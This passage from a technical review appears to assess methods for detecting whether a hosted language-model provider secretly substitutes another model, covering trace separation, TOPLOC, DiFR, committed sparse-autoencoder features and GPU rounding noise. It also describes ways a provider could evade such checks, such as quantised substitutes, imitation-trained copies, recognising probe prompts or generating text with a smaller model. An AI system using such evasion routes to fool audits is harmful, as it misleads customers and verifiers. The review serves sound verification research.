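For the first pair, the divergence peaks in stage 3 instead of growing steadily with depth, and its lowest value after the first convolution is at the end of stage 4. Anchuri and colleagues take the unusually high 0.719 for the dog breeds as a sign that fine-grained tasks amplify separation. However, the mean separation value was lower for the breeds than for the pair that shared the dog/cat task. The 0.719 also comes from only 26 images. A two-class model has at most two units in its final layer, so the 6,500 paths can have drawn at most 52 distinct activations from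 each model. With so few values, two samples often overlap little by chance, which raises the estimated divergence.

Trace separation is a claim about queries on which two models' outputs are far apart, but the dog/cat and dog/squirrel models gave the same answer on the dog images. The experiment is still relevant because, if the traces are always at least τ apart, the conditional statement in the definition holds whatever the outputs are. However, a customer loses most on queries where the models disagree, and Anchuri and colleagues don't report separation values for those. They also don't report output distances or the values of δ, τ and ε from their estimation procedure.

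### Llama-2 and its chat version

The language-model experiment is closer to a substitution that might really occur. The advertised model was Llama-2-7B-chat, and the substitute was the base model that Meta fine-tuned for dialogue to make it. Both have 32 transformer blocks, each with an attention part and a fully connected part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Anchuri and colleagues first compared the weights. For each matrix, they took the square root of the sum of squared differences and divided it by the square root of the sum of the matrix's own squared entries. This relative difference averaged 0.052 over 291 matrices. It was 0.063 to 0.066 for attention and MLP matrices, 0.010 for normalisation weights and 0.124 for the output matrix. The separation value does not include the substitute's output matrix, the kind of matrix that changed most.

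They then ran both models on 25 token sequences and made 290 layer-by-layer comparisons for each sequence. That number matches nine sets of weights in each of the 32 blocks, plus the final normalisation and the output matrix. The mean separation value rose with depth in the network.

| Transformer blocks | Mean separation value |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.013 to 0.092 |
| 9 to 24 | about 0.096 to 0.123 |
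| 25 | 0.130 |
| 30 | 0.181 |
| 31 (last) | 0.267 |

The median difference across the 290 comparisons was about 0.105, and all the differences were above 0.01. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured a middle layer of the same 7B base model. The median activation size there was about 0.2, and only 1% of activations exceeded about 1.1, although the largest reached 2,622. A difference of 0.105 is therefore about half the size of a typical activation in that layer. This is only a rough guide because the paper measured the running total that passes from block to block, while the 290 comparisons also cover the steps inside the blocks.

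Anchuri and colleagues attribute the contrast between similar weights and dissimilar activations to the network's non-linear functions, but that explanation may be unnecessary. The weight difference (0.052) is a ratio and the separation value (0.105) is an absolute amount, so they are not on the same scale. Small differences also add up over many layers, even in a linear network. If each of 32 blocks added an independent relative error of 6%, the total would be about 34% (6% × √32).

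They measured only selected units because they considered the two models too large for a comparison of whole layers. They argue that this is enough because traces that differ along one path must differ as a whole. Such a difference does show that the traces are not identical, but trace separation requires a minimum average distance, which a few sampled units can only estimate. A fuller comparison would not take much storage, since the 50 million activations in the trace they committed for one run fill about 100 megabytes at two bytes each.

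As a robustness check, they also picked the unit with the smallest separation value in each layer and reported consistent results, without giving figures. This is surprising. If the differences in a layer of 4,096 units were normally distributed around zero, with an average size of 0.1, the smallest would typically be about 0.00004, which is below the 0.0001 they treat as possible noise. Either the differences have an unusual distribution, or "consistent" refers to something other than the size of the values.

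### Why the values rise with depth

Anchuri and colleagues say the low values in the first blocks suggest that fine-tuning leaves basic feature extraction largely unchanged. They explain the low values in the classifiers' first layers similarly, saying that both models learned comparable low-level features. The separation value would be low in early layers whether or not these explanations are true.

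The formula gives exactly zero at the first layer for any two models. All three classifier pairs had a divergence of zero at the first convolution, as expected if Anchuri and colleagues calculated the divergence from the terms of the formula. If they used each model's own activations instead, the divergence may have been zero because further training hardly changed the first layer. They describe ResNet-18 as pre-trained, so both models in a pair probably started from the same weights. Either way, the zeros would not show that two models had separately learned the same features.

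In Llama-2, the first step looks up a list of numbers for each token, and the formula would give zero here too. By block 0, differences can come only from the two lookup tables and the few matrices already passed. Each block then adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and differences accumulate. The separation value would therefore tend to rise even if fine-tuning had changed every block by the same amount.

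Judging by the weights, it seems to have done roughly that, at least in the MLPs. Their relative differences averaged about 0.06 and varied by only ±0.003, so early MLPs are unlikely to have changed much less than late ones.

A better test of the "similar early layers" reading would give both versions of a layer the same activations and compare the results:

| φ(aᵢ₋₁Wᵢ) − φ(aᵢ₋₁W′ᵢ) |

For the toy pair on the input (2, 1), this is 1 for the first hidden unit and 0 for both outputs, which correctly places the changed weight in the hidden layer, whereas the separation value suggests the opposite.

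Part of the rise may also come from activations growing larger in later layers. In transformers like Llama-2, each block normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard size, but adds its output to the running total without normalising it. *Peri-LN* (2025) explains that this allows the variance of the running total to build up, and *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth by orders of magnitude between the first and last layers. If two models' activations differ by 10% everywhere, the absolute difference is 0.02 where activations are around 0.2, but 0.2 where they are around 2.

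A good objection to this is that blocks read normalised inputs, so a block's computation depends far more on the direction of the running total than on its size (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). In each Llama-2 block, five of the nine sets of weights act directly on normalised inputs: three at the start of the attention part and two at the start of the MLP. Growth in the running total does not by itself enlarge the separation values for these five sets.

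But normalisation ends by multiplying each number by a learned gain, which reintroduces differences in scale. Srivastava and Kanan found that in Llama-2-7B, the gains in front of the MLPs rise almost steadily from layer to layer, so later MLPs tend to receive larger numbers even after normalisation.

The mean separation value is about 20 times as high in the last block as in the first, but the published figures don't show how much of this increase is due to larger activations. Dividing each layer's difference by the typical size of its activations would help separate the two. This matters because Anchuri and colleagues expect later blocks to make models easier to tell apart. Rounding errors also tend to grow with the size of the numbers involved, so a larger absolute difference is not necessarily easier to distinguish from honest noise. The experiments include no same-model control for that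 noise.

### How much the samples can support

Suppose we fix a trace threshold in advance, test n independent queries, and find that the traces are far enough apart on all of them. If the true failure rate is ε, the probability of this result is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 25 Llama-2 sequences, the formula gives about 11%. The table applies it to all four experiments, assuming that the inputs are independent and that the threshold was set beforehand, just below the observed minimum.

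| Experiment | Inputs | Measurements | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog/cat and dog/squirrel | 3,522 | 176,100 paths | 0.09% |
| Dog/cat, disjoint dog pictures | 2,509 | not given | 0.12% |
| Dog breeds | 26 | 6,500 paths | 10.9% |
| Llama-2 base and chat | 25 | 7,250 layer comparisons | 11.3% |

Anchuri and colleagues use a 1% failure rate as an example target in their estimation procedure. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would require at least 299 independent sequences without a failure, and they have less than a tenth of that number for language models.

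The number of paths doesn't enter the calculation because paths through the same input are not independent. They share an image and often some units. If an image produces similar activations in both models, it will probably do so on many of its 250 paths. Extra paths make the average for each image more precise, but with quickly diminishing returns. If the separation values of two paths through the same image have a correlation of 0.1, then 6,500 paths over 26 images give an estimate of the overall mean about as precise as 250 independent paths would. If the correlation is 0.5, the equivalent number is about 52.

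The experiments used very few models, and adding more inputs wouldn't change that. We can learn a lot about one pair of classifiers from the 3,522 dog images, but little about the next pair someone might train. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) makes the same point about its test of whether two models share an ancestor. Models descended from one root are not independent samples, so the effective sample size depends on the number of independent roots, not the number of pairs. The Llama-2 experiment has one root and one pair, so n = 1, and the formula above allows a failure rate of 95% among other pairs.

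Chen and colleagues prove a related limit for comparisons with reruns. If fine-tuning changes a model no more than rerunning the same fine-tuning does, the base model behaves like one more run. With k reruns, the probability that the base model is farther from every run than any two runs are from each other can then be as high as 1/(k + 1). With four reruns, this assumption alone therefore can't put the probability of a chance result below 20%, however large the difference is. A large effect is still persuasive if it reappears in another model, and Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for supervised fine-tuning in Llama-3.1-8B. Anchuri and colleagues have not repeated their language-model experiment on a second pair.

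Another limitation is that the pair compared, the base and chat versions of Llama-2 from 2023, are the same size and cost about the same to run. A provider trying to save money would more likely substitute a quantised copy or a smaller model, and the experiments include neither. The pair is more relevant to a provider that replaces a safety-trained model with one that refuses fewer requests, since the base model lacks the chat version's safety training. Even then, the experiment covers only a provider that submits the substitute's real trace, not one that forges a trace.

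### Replications

The paper appeared at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, but as of December 2026 no one seems to have published an attempt to repeat its separation measurements. The closest later work is *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026). In that scheme, the provider commits to features that a separate network extracts from one layer, so the results don't test the earlier measurements.

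HackQuest's *A verifiable-inference marketplace for the agent economy, on Arbitrum*, an undated project page, describes a prototype that re-implements the random path test on a blockchain. The prototype's network has layers of 3, 8, 4 and 2 units and uses fixed-point arithmetic so that honest runs agree exactly. The page reports no separation values, and support for real language models is planned but not yet built.

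## Is the difference larger than the variation between honest runs?

The same model can give slightly different activations on the same input, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. To avoid accusing honest providers, a verifier should treat a difference as evidence of a substitute only if it exceeds this variation. Large changes, such as a different model or 4-bit weights, clearly exceed it. Whether 8-bit formats do depends on how closely the verifier's hardware and software match the provider's.

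### Why the same model gives different numbers

Models often store activations in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number. It is so coarse that between 256 and 512 only the even numbers are available. Suppose a computer adds 256, 1 and 1 in this format and rounds after every step. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 258:

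(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Each activation in a large model is a sum of thousands of products, and graphics processors (GPUs) add parts of that sum in parallel. They usually keep the running totals at higher precision than bfloat16, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit precision that amounts to adding 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005. The exact total is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

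Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the chip's design fixes the order of additions within small blocks of a matrix multiplication. Above that level, software divides the sum in a way that depends on the software version and the shapes of the matrices. Those shapes depend on the batch size, the number of requests the provider processes together. A customer's activations can therefore change because more people are using the service, although what the other people wrote made no difference in Cankaya's tests.

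Small differences in one layer carry over into all later ones. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs.

Anchuri and colleagues write their local check as an exact equality between a claimed activation and the value the verifier computes from its parents, so an honest provider that added the products in another order could fail it. Their cut-off for possible noise, an average difference of 0.0001, also looks too low for bfloat16, where neighbouring values around 0.2 are 0.001 apart. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, two software libraries running the same layer on the same GPU disagreed on 42% of its outputs, typically by one or two such steps. For activations around 0.2, that is an average difference of at least 0.0004, which is above the cut-off but far below the median separation value of 0.105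 for Llama-2.

### Choosing a tolerance

A verifier can accept small differences, but no tolerance will separate honest runs from substitutes if their differences overlap. Suppose five honest runs differ from the verifier's own run by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and five runs of a substitute differ by 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. A tolerance of 0.03 rejects every substitute run but also rejects one of the five honest runs. Raising it to 0.05 accepts all the honest runs but also accepts one substitute run.

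The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common summary of this trade-off. The curve plots the share of substitutes caught against the share of honest runs rejected as the tolerance varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen substitute run differs by more than a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, this is true of 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means some tolerance separates the two groups perfectly.

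A test with a high AUC can still be inadequate in practice if most runs are honest. If one answer in 1,000 comes from a substitute and the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, about ten out of eleven alarms are false, even if it catches every substitute. Researchers therefore also report what share of substitutes a test catches when its false-alarm rate must stay below 1%.

The tolerance can come from theory or from measurements, and *TAO* (2025) describes a system that uses both for each operation in a network. In theory, each rounding multiplies the exact result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. When a computer adds 4,096 products, the error can reach roughly 4,096u, or 0.00024, of the sum of their absolute values. But rounding errors go in both directions, and if they were independent, the typical error would be nearer 64u, or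 0.000004, of that sum. A tolerance set at the worst case never rejects an honest sum, but it lets a cheat introduce an error about 64 times the typical one.

A tight tolerance on a single layer catches cheating that changes outputs a lot but misses changes about as small as rounding itself. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, deliberately introduced faults into 8-bit layers and compared the results with correct ones. A tolerance of one bfloat16 step missed four of the five kinds of fault in the final scaling and rounding, because those faults never moved an output by more than one step. Supplying the wrong numbers to a layer moved outputs by up to tens of thousands of steps.

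Accepting a wider range of setups makes real differences harder to detect. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied the weights in quantised model files, which also vary with the software that produced them. They found that random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from this variation, and the share grew as they allowed for more build environments. Their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit.

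### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation between honest runs and the effect of substitutions with the same test. Once every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 activations in the model's last hidden layer that are largest in absolute value, along with their positions. It packs them into the coefficients of a polynomial, and the resulting record takes 258 bytes. Storing the full layer for all 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes in Llama-3.1-8B.

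The verifier then feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than generating the text, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. It finds the 128 largest activations and compares them with the values the polynomial gives for those positions. If the provider didn't record a position, the polynomial gives an essentially arbitrary value there, which usually won't match.

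The verifier compares the exponents and mantissas of bfloat16 numbers. The exponent gives the two powers of two that a number lies between, and the mantissa gives its position on a scale of 128 equal steps between them. For example, 5 lies between 4 and 8, on step 32. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, and rejects the record if their mean difference is above 10 steps or their median difference is above 8.

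Ong and colleagues use the largest activations because small ones often result from large numbers that nearly cancel, which leaves mostly rounding error. In 2,000 queries to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations but for 91.5% of all 4,096.

They used three models of 8 to 10 billion weights to generate 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts, and varied the GPUs. In separate tests, they varied the attention software, the model and the prompt.

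| Change | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| None, except GPUs or attention software | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The test also caught providers that ran bfloat16 when they should have used 32-bit numbers. The exponents could agree in all 128 places, but the average mantissa difference was at least 27,892 steps of the 32-bit format. The threshold was 256 steps, and honest runs stayed below 181.

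Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics, so the figure doesn't show how well the thresholds would work on new data. The wide gap between 28 and 125 suggests that the thresholds would still separate different models, but none of the substitutes tested was a near-copy. In preliminary tests with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), the margin was small, and the researchers think reliable detection may require the same devices and attention software on both sides. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

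*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a language model using text generated on computers its organisers did not control. The project used TOPLOC to check that those computers had run the right model.

### DiFR: comparing random projections

Quantised copies are the substitutes a provider has most reason to use, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tested them directly. Their method for activations, Activation-DiFR, works as follows for each token:

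1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same table P, with k rows and D columns. D is the number of units in the layer, often 4,096 or more, and k is much smaller, for example 8. The rows are random but perpendicular to each other.
2. The provider runs the model, takes the layer's activations a, and sends f = Pa, which is a list of only k numbers.
3. The verifier runs the advertised model on the same text, obtains its own activations â, and computes f̂ = Pâ.
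4. The verifier measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖, averages it over several tokens, and compares the average with a threshold.

In the toy networks, the provider's hidden state on the input (2, 1) was (4, 3) and the verifier's was (3, 3), a distance of 1. If P has the single row (0.6, 0.8), they get 4.8 and 4.2 after projection, a distance of 0.6. For rows of length 1, projection multiplies the squared distance by k/D on average, which is 1/2 here. Honest noise shrinks in the same proportion. With a larger k, the result depends less on which rows were drawn.

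A random projection also helps when only a few units differ, which a verifier that reads single units would probably miss. Each number the projection produces mixes all the units, so the expected squared distance is the same whether the difference is in one unit or spread over all of them. However, the verifier has to run the whole model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network. The reference setup used bfloat16 on Nvidia H200 GPUs with vLLM, a program that serves models to users. For the honest variations, the researchers used A100 GPUs, split the model across four GPUs, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face software. For the dishonest runs, they quantised the weights to 4 bits or stored the KV cache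 in FP8. The KV cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

They fitted the detectors on half the tokens and tested them on the other half. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: AUC below 1% false alarms | FP8 cache: AUC | FP8 cache: AUC below 1% false alarms |
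|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

With 4-bit weights, comparing activations over two tokens is enough for an AUC above 0.999, and four tokens are enough even if the verifier tolerates few false alarms. Comparing only the chosen tokens, with the random seed fixed, took about 300 tokens to reach the same AUC, because the quantised model picked the same token as the reference 93% of the time. A matching token gives no sign of a substitution, but the activations differ even when the tokens match. This experiment is better evidence than the Llama-2 one that near-copies leave different traces, because it includes honest runs for comparison and a substitute that saves money.

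The researchers drew each pair of tokens at random from all the answers in a setup, so the two tokens usually came from different answers. Tokens from the same answer share a context and may be less informative together, so a customer who wants to check a single answer may need more than two.

### Where honest noise hides a substitute

The FP8 cache was harder to detect than the 4-bit weights, and much harder when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. With Activation-DiFR, the provider can send less data by sending fewer numbers or skipping tokens. Detecting an FP8 cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999 at false-alarm rates below 1% required 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes per token in the same two cases.

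Changing from vLLM to Hugging Face had an even larger effect. Under Hugging Face, with the same weights and type of GPU, Qwen3-30B-A3B picked the same token as the reference only 95% of the time, compared with 96% under vLLM with an FP8 cache. By this measure, an honest run was further from the reference than a quantised one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of their main set of honest runs. When they included those runs, the FP8 cache became difficult to detect. The two smaller models showed little of this variation.

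Quantising the weights themselves to FP8 left 97% of the tokens unchanged, so a substitute with FP8 weights is probably no easier to detect than an FP8 cache. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another auditing proposal, assumes that numerical error gives a stable, predictable spread of distances, while substitution or aggressive quantisation gives much larger ones. The DiFR results fit that assumption for 4-bit weights, but for 8-bit formats the outcome depends on which setups count as honest. More data cannot settle that choice, because it is about what customers should tolerate.

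The same experiments show that a high AUC can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the correct model with the wrong random seed, which changes the choice of tokens but not the weights or the precision. Activation-DiFR still gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When only false-alarm rates below 1% were counted, the AUC was about 0.51, close to chance. The higher AUC probably arose because the honest set mixed several setups while each dishonest run used only one, and the researchers warn that a classifier can pick up such hardware differences.

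The seed test also shows that both methods check only whether the advertised model produces the recorded activations when it reads the text, not whether that model wrote the text. Ong and colleagues note that a provider could write an answer with a small model and then run the large one over it to produce a valid record.

### Traces also identify hardware and software

Honest noise is partly predictable, because the same GPU and software tend to produce the same deviations. Wimbauer and colleagues showed that these deviations are enough to identify a provider's setup from its output text alone. They ran three language models on 30 combinations of four inference engines, six attention programs and three GPU types. They trained classifiers on the models' answers to prompts where small numerical changes can alter the answer, such as yes/no questions on which a model is nearly undecided.

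When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one setup and 56% on another, so the same weights led to opposite answers. The output threshold δ in the definition of trace separation has to allow for changes this large between runs of the same model.

When the models always output the most likely token, the classifiers identified the engine, the attention program and the GPU without error, and 113 prompts were enough. When the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, average accuracy fell to 76–80% for the engine (guessing would give 25%), 46–71% for the attention program (17%), and 58–78% for the GPU (33%). The method needs reference runs from the candidate setups, so it may not work on a provider with private software.

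A trace can therefore differ systematically from the one a verifier expects because the provider uses a different GPU. Averaging over more tokens reduces random variation but not this constant gap, so with enough tokens a test can distinguish an A100 from an H100 as well as one model from another.

Cankaya compared several such gaps. The baseline was the distance between output log-probabilities when the same setup ran on two types of GPU. The table shows how much larger that distance became when something else changed too.

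| Additional change | Distance relative to the GPU baseline |
|---|---|
| One 4-bit quantisation method for another | 26.7 |
| Attention software | 10.5 |
| Batch size | 1.08 |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | 0.90 |

Replacing one 4-bit version of a model with another produces a distance clearly above the baseline, while a change in batch size is almost undetectable. But changing the attention software produces a distance ten times the baseline, even though the weights stay the same. A verifier that had measured the variation between honest runs only across GPUs could mistake this software change for a substituted model.

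### Inference without noise

If setups leave such regular marks, a verifier who knows the setup might predict them exactly. Cankaya found that repeated runs under fixed conditions gave identical results, down to the last bit, without special settings that slow the model down. To make a run reproducible, the provider has to record five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the quantised form it uses
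- how it splits the model across GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it adds one whole number to the record per step. If the provider mixes reading prompts and writing answers in one batch, it must also record each request's length and whether it was reading or writing.

The exception is software that uses atomic additions, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order changes from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain programs for models with integer-quantised weights. Qwen3-8B in one 4-bit format gave results that varied between runs with an older program but not with a newer one.

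The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors (CPUs) that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. On an attention block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million intermediate values, and it also reproduced complete runs of the model on an A100. It failed on some short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's library switches to proprietary code. In one such case, 38% of a layer's outputs were wrong. The program does not yet cover chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, although the outputs of those models were reproducible on real GPUs.

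If honest runs have no noise, the tolerance can be zero. An FP8 cache or a lightly fine-tuned copy then fails if any checked activation differs at all. If a verifier reads only a few activations, its chance of catching the change depends on how many activations differ, however small the differences are. An exact local check would also become workable, provided the verifier knows the order in which the provider added the products. A mismatch would still prove only that something in the provider's report was wrong, possibly the batch size rather than the model.

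The sample-size formula from the previous section also determines how many answers to check. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its answers, a verifier that rechecks 3,200 of them at random has a 96% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya estimates that, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and answers of 6,000 tokens, three server CPUs could do the arithmetic in a day. Imitating the GPU's order of additions multiplies the work by at least ten, so about 30 CPUs would be needed. Checking ten times as many answers of 100,000 tokens each would take at least 2,750 CPUs. That is little computing power compared with what a large provider uses, but far more than a customer would devote to one answer.

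Another approach is to change the computation so that order no longer matters. Some providers use software that gives the same result for any batch size. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced throughput by about 20%, and a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its own version has very little effect on performance. Using whole numbers is a more general solution, because adding them involves no rounding as long as the total fits in the available space. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on CPUs and GPUs with this approach.

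Ordinary 8-bit models add whole numbers, then multiply the total by scaling factors and round. In the study of 8-bit layers mentioned above, Chen restricted these factors to powers of two, so the order of the multiplications no longer affects the result. Two programs that had disagreed on almost every layer then agreed on all of them, and produced identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. Providers willing to serve a model in this form could therefore get exact agreement between the two programs with almost no loss of quality, though Chen tested it on only one type of GPU.

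## Do other studies of language models find separable activations?

Researchers have compared language models' activations for other purposes, such as finding out whether one model descends from another, and they can easily tell unrelated models apart. But most of these studies don't use "different" in the sense that trace separation requires, and some deliberately count a fine-tuned copy as the same model. There is much less evidence that a verifier could tell the advertised model from a close relative.

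### Sparse features and stored references

The most direct test is *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, the April 2026 scheme in which a provider commits to features of one layer instead of the whole trace. Its author, Ziyang Liu, obtains the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activations. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the chosen layer has 3,584 units and the autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 114 are active on an average token.

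For each token, the provider keeps the 32 largest features with their values, and commits to them before it learns which tokens the verifier will check. The verifier compares them with references that Liu prepared from 96 probe prompts. The prompts cover eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual recall and working out what a pronoun refers to. Liu ran each prompt through the advertised model with several number formats and attention programs. For each of the prompt's 32 main features, this gave an average value μ and a typical variation σ between honest runs. The score of a token against one probe is

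z = (1/32) · Σⱼ |fⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

where fⱼ is the value the provider committed for feature j, or zero if that feature isn't among its 32. If μ is 5.0 and σ is 0.2, a committed value of 5.1 adds 0.5 to the sum, and a missing feature adds 25. The verifier averages z over the probes and rejects the provider if the average is above a threshold. Like trace separation, this compares numbers at fixed positions in a list. But it uses only one layer, and it measures differences in units of honest noise, not as absolute amounts.

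Across the honest setups, the features moved by 2.1% at the median and 6.5% at the 95th percentile. Liu set each threshold at about the highest score of any honest run, then tested substitutes for three advertised models.

| Advertised model | Honest runs | Threshold | Lowest reported score, ordinary substitute | Lowest reported score, substitute trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 112 | 1.509 | 52.4 | 4.19 |
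| Gemma-2-2B | 64 | 1.09 | 205.6 | 105.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64 | 1.09 | 280.2 | 43.7 |

The test rejected all 17 substitutes in the main count. The one that came closest to passing, at 2.78 times the threshold, was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B that Liu had trained to reproduce the activations of Qwen3-1.7B. This training made the copy's perplexity on ordinary text 55% worse.

The very high scores of the ordinary substitutes are less informative than they look. An autoencoder works only on activations in its own model's format, so Liu fitted a linear map to translate each substitute's activations into that format. For Phi-3.5-mini and OLMo-2-7B, the maps predicted Qwen3-1.7B's activations on new text worse than a constant guess would have. The autoencoder therefore received input unlike what it was designed for, and would probably have produced the wrong features however similar the two models were.

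The thresholds also rest on few honest runs. Liu first set the threshold for Qwen3-1.7B at 1.13, after 64 honest runs that all stayed below it. But 24 of 48 further honest runs, with other random seeds, exceeded 1.13 and would have failed the test. Liu then raised the threshold to 1.509, the maximum over all 112 runs, but did not test it on another fresh set. If the 112 runs were independent, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6% by the sample-size formula used earlier. However, the runs come in groups of four token positions, and scores within a group have a correlation of about 0.88. The 112 runs are therefore equivalent to about 31 independent runs, which raises the limit to about 9%.

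### Do the probes suit ordinary queries?

Liu also calculated the lowest score a provider could get by inventing a list of 32 features without running the advertised model. Each feature lowers the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the others chosen, so the best list is the 32 features that lower it most. Liu states that any invented list scores at least 37.11. The best possible list for Qwen3-1.7B scores 44.24, or 29 times the threshold.

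This calculation covers every possible list of 32 features, including the one that the advertised model produces. No token, even from an honest provider, can therefore score below 44.24 if the verifier compares it with all 96 references. The honest runs scored at most 1.509, so Liu presumably compared each probe prompt only with its own reference.

The references cover topics such as arithmetic and pronouns, so a customer's question about baking has no reference of its own. If none of its features appears in the references, it scores 57.38 against the full set, whichever model answered it. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier would need references for the customer's actual text, which it could get by running the advertised model on that text, as TOPLOC and DiFR do. Matching each prompt with its own reference would also weaken the bound on invented features, because a provider that recognised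 a probe prompt could copy its published values.

Liu is careful about the limits of the results, and does not claim any of the following:

- cryptographic security, or proof that the provider computed the committed features from the customer's query
- detection of a model that someone has retrained in full to match the references
- resistance to stronger attackers who optimise against the scoring rule
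- that cheating never pays (on the one setup measured, running the advertised model just to produce the commitment cost 97% as much time as honest service)
- protection for sessions that nobody audits
- the same results for other models, particularly those with 70 billion weights or more

### REEF and the geometry of related models

Two further studies try to establish whether one public model descends from another, which matters to developers who want to enforce a licence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of geometric similarity. Feed the same inputs to both models and shift each unit's activations so that they average zero. Then take the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model, which gives a table K for the first model and a table L for the second. The similarity is

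CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

It reaches 1 when the two tables are proportional. The models can have different numbers of units because the formula never compares a unit of one with a unit of the other.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and its activations on three inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). In a second model, these points are rotated 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The dot products are the same in both models, so CKA is 1. But subtracting the activations unit by unit, as the trace distance does, gives an average absolute difference of 1.

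Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with other models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. CKA similarity averaged 0.9585 for models derived from Llama-2-7B and 0.2361 for unrelated ones. Amber and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture as Llama but were trained separately, also had low similarity to it. The mathematics model Llemma still scored 0.9962 at layer 18 after 700 billion tokens of further training. Versions of Llama-2 cut down to 1.3 billion weights scored at least 0.9368.

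These results show that unrelated models organise their inputs differently, but REEF would be a poor test for substitution because it is designed to recognise derived models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and a 4-bit copy, as Llama-2. It therefore rates the base and chat models as nearly identical, although Anchuri and colleagues reported them as clearly separated. Both findings can hold because fine-tuning can change individual activations while leaving the overall arrangement of the inputs almost intact.

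### Independence tests

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) frames the same question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that two models started from independently drawn random weights, so two models with different seeds count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

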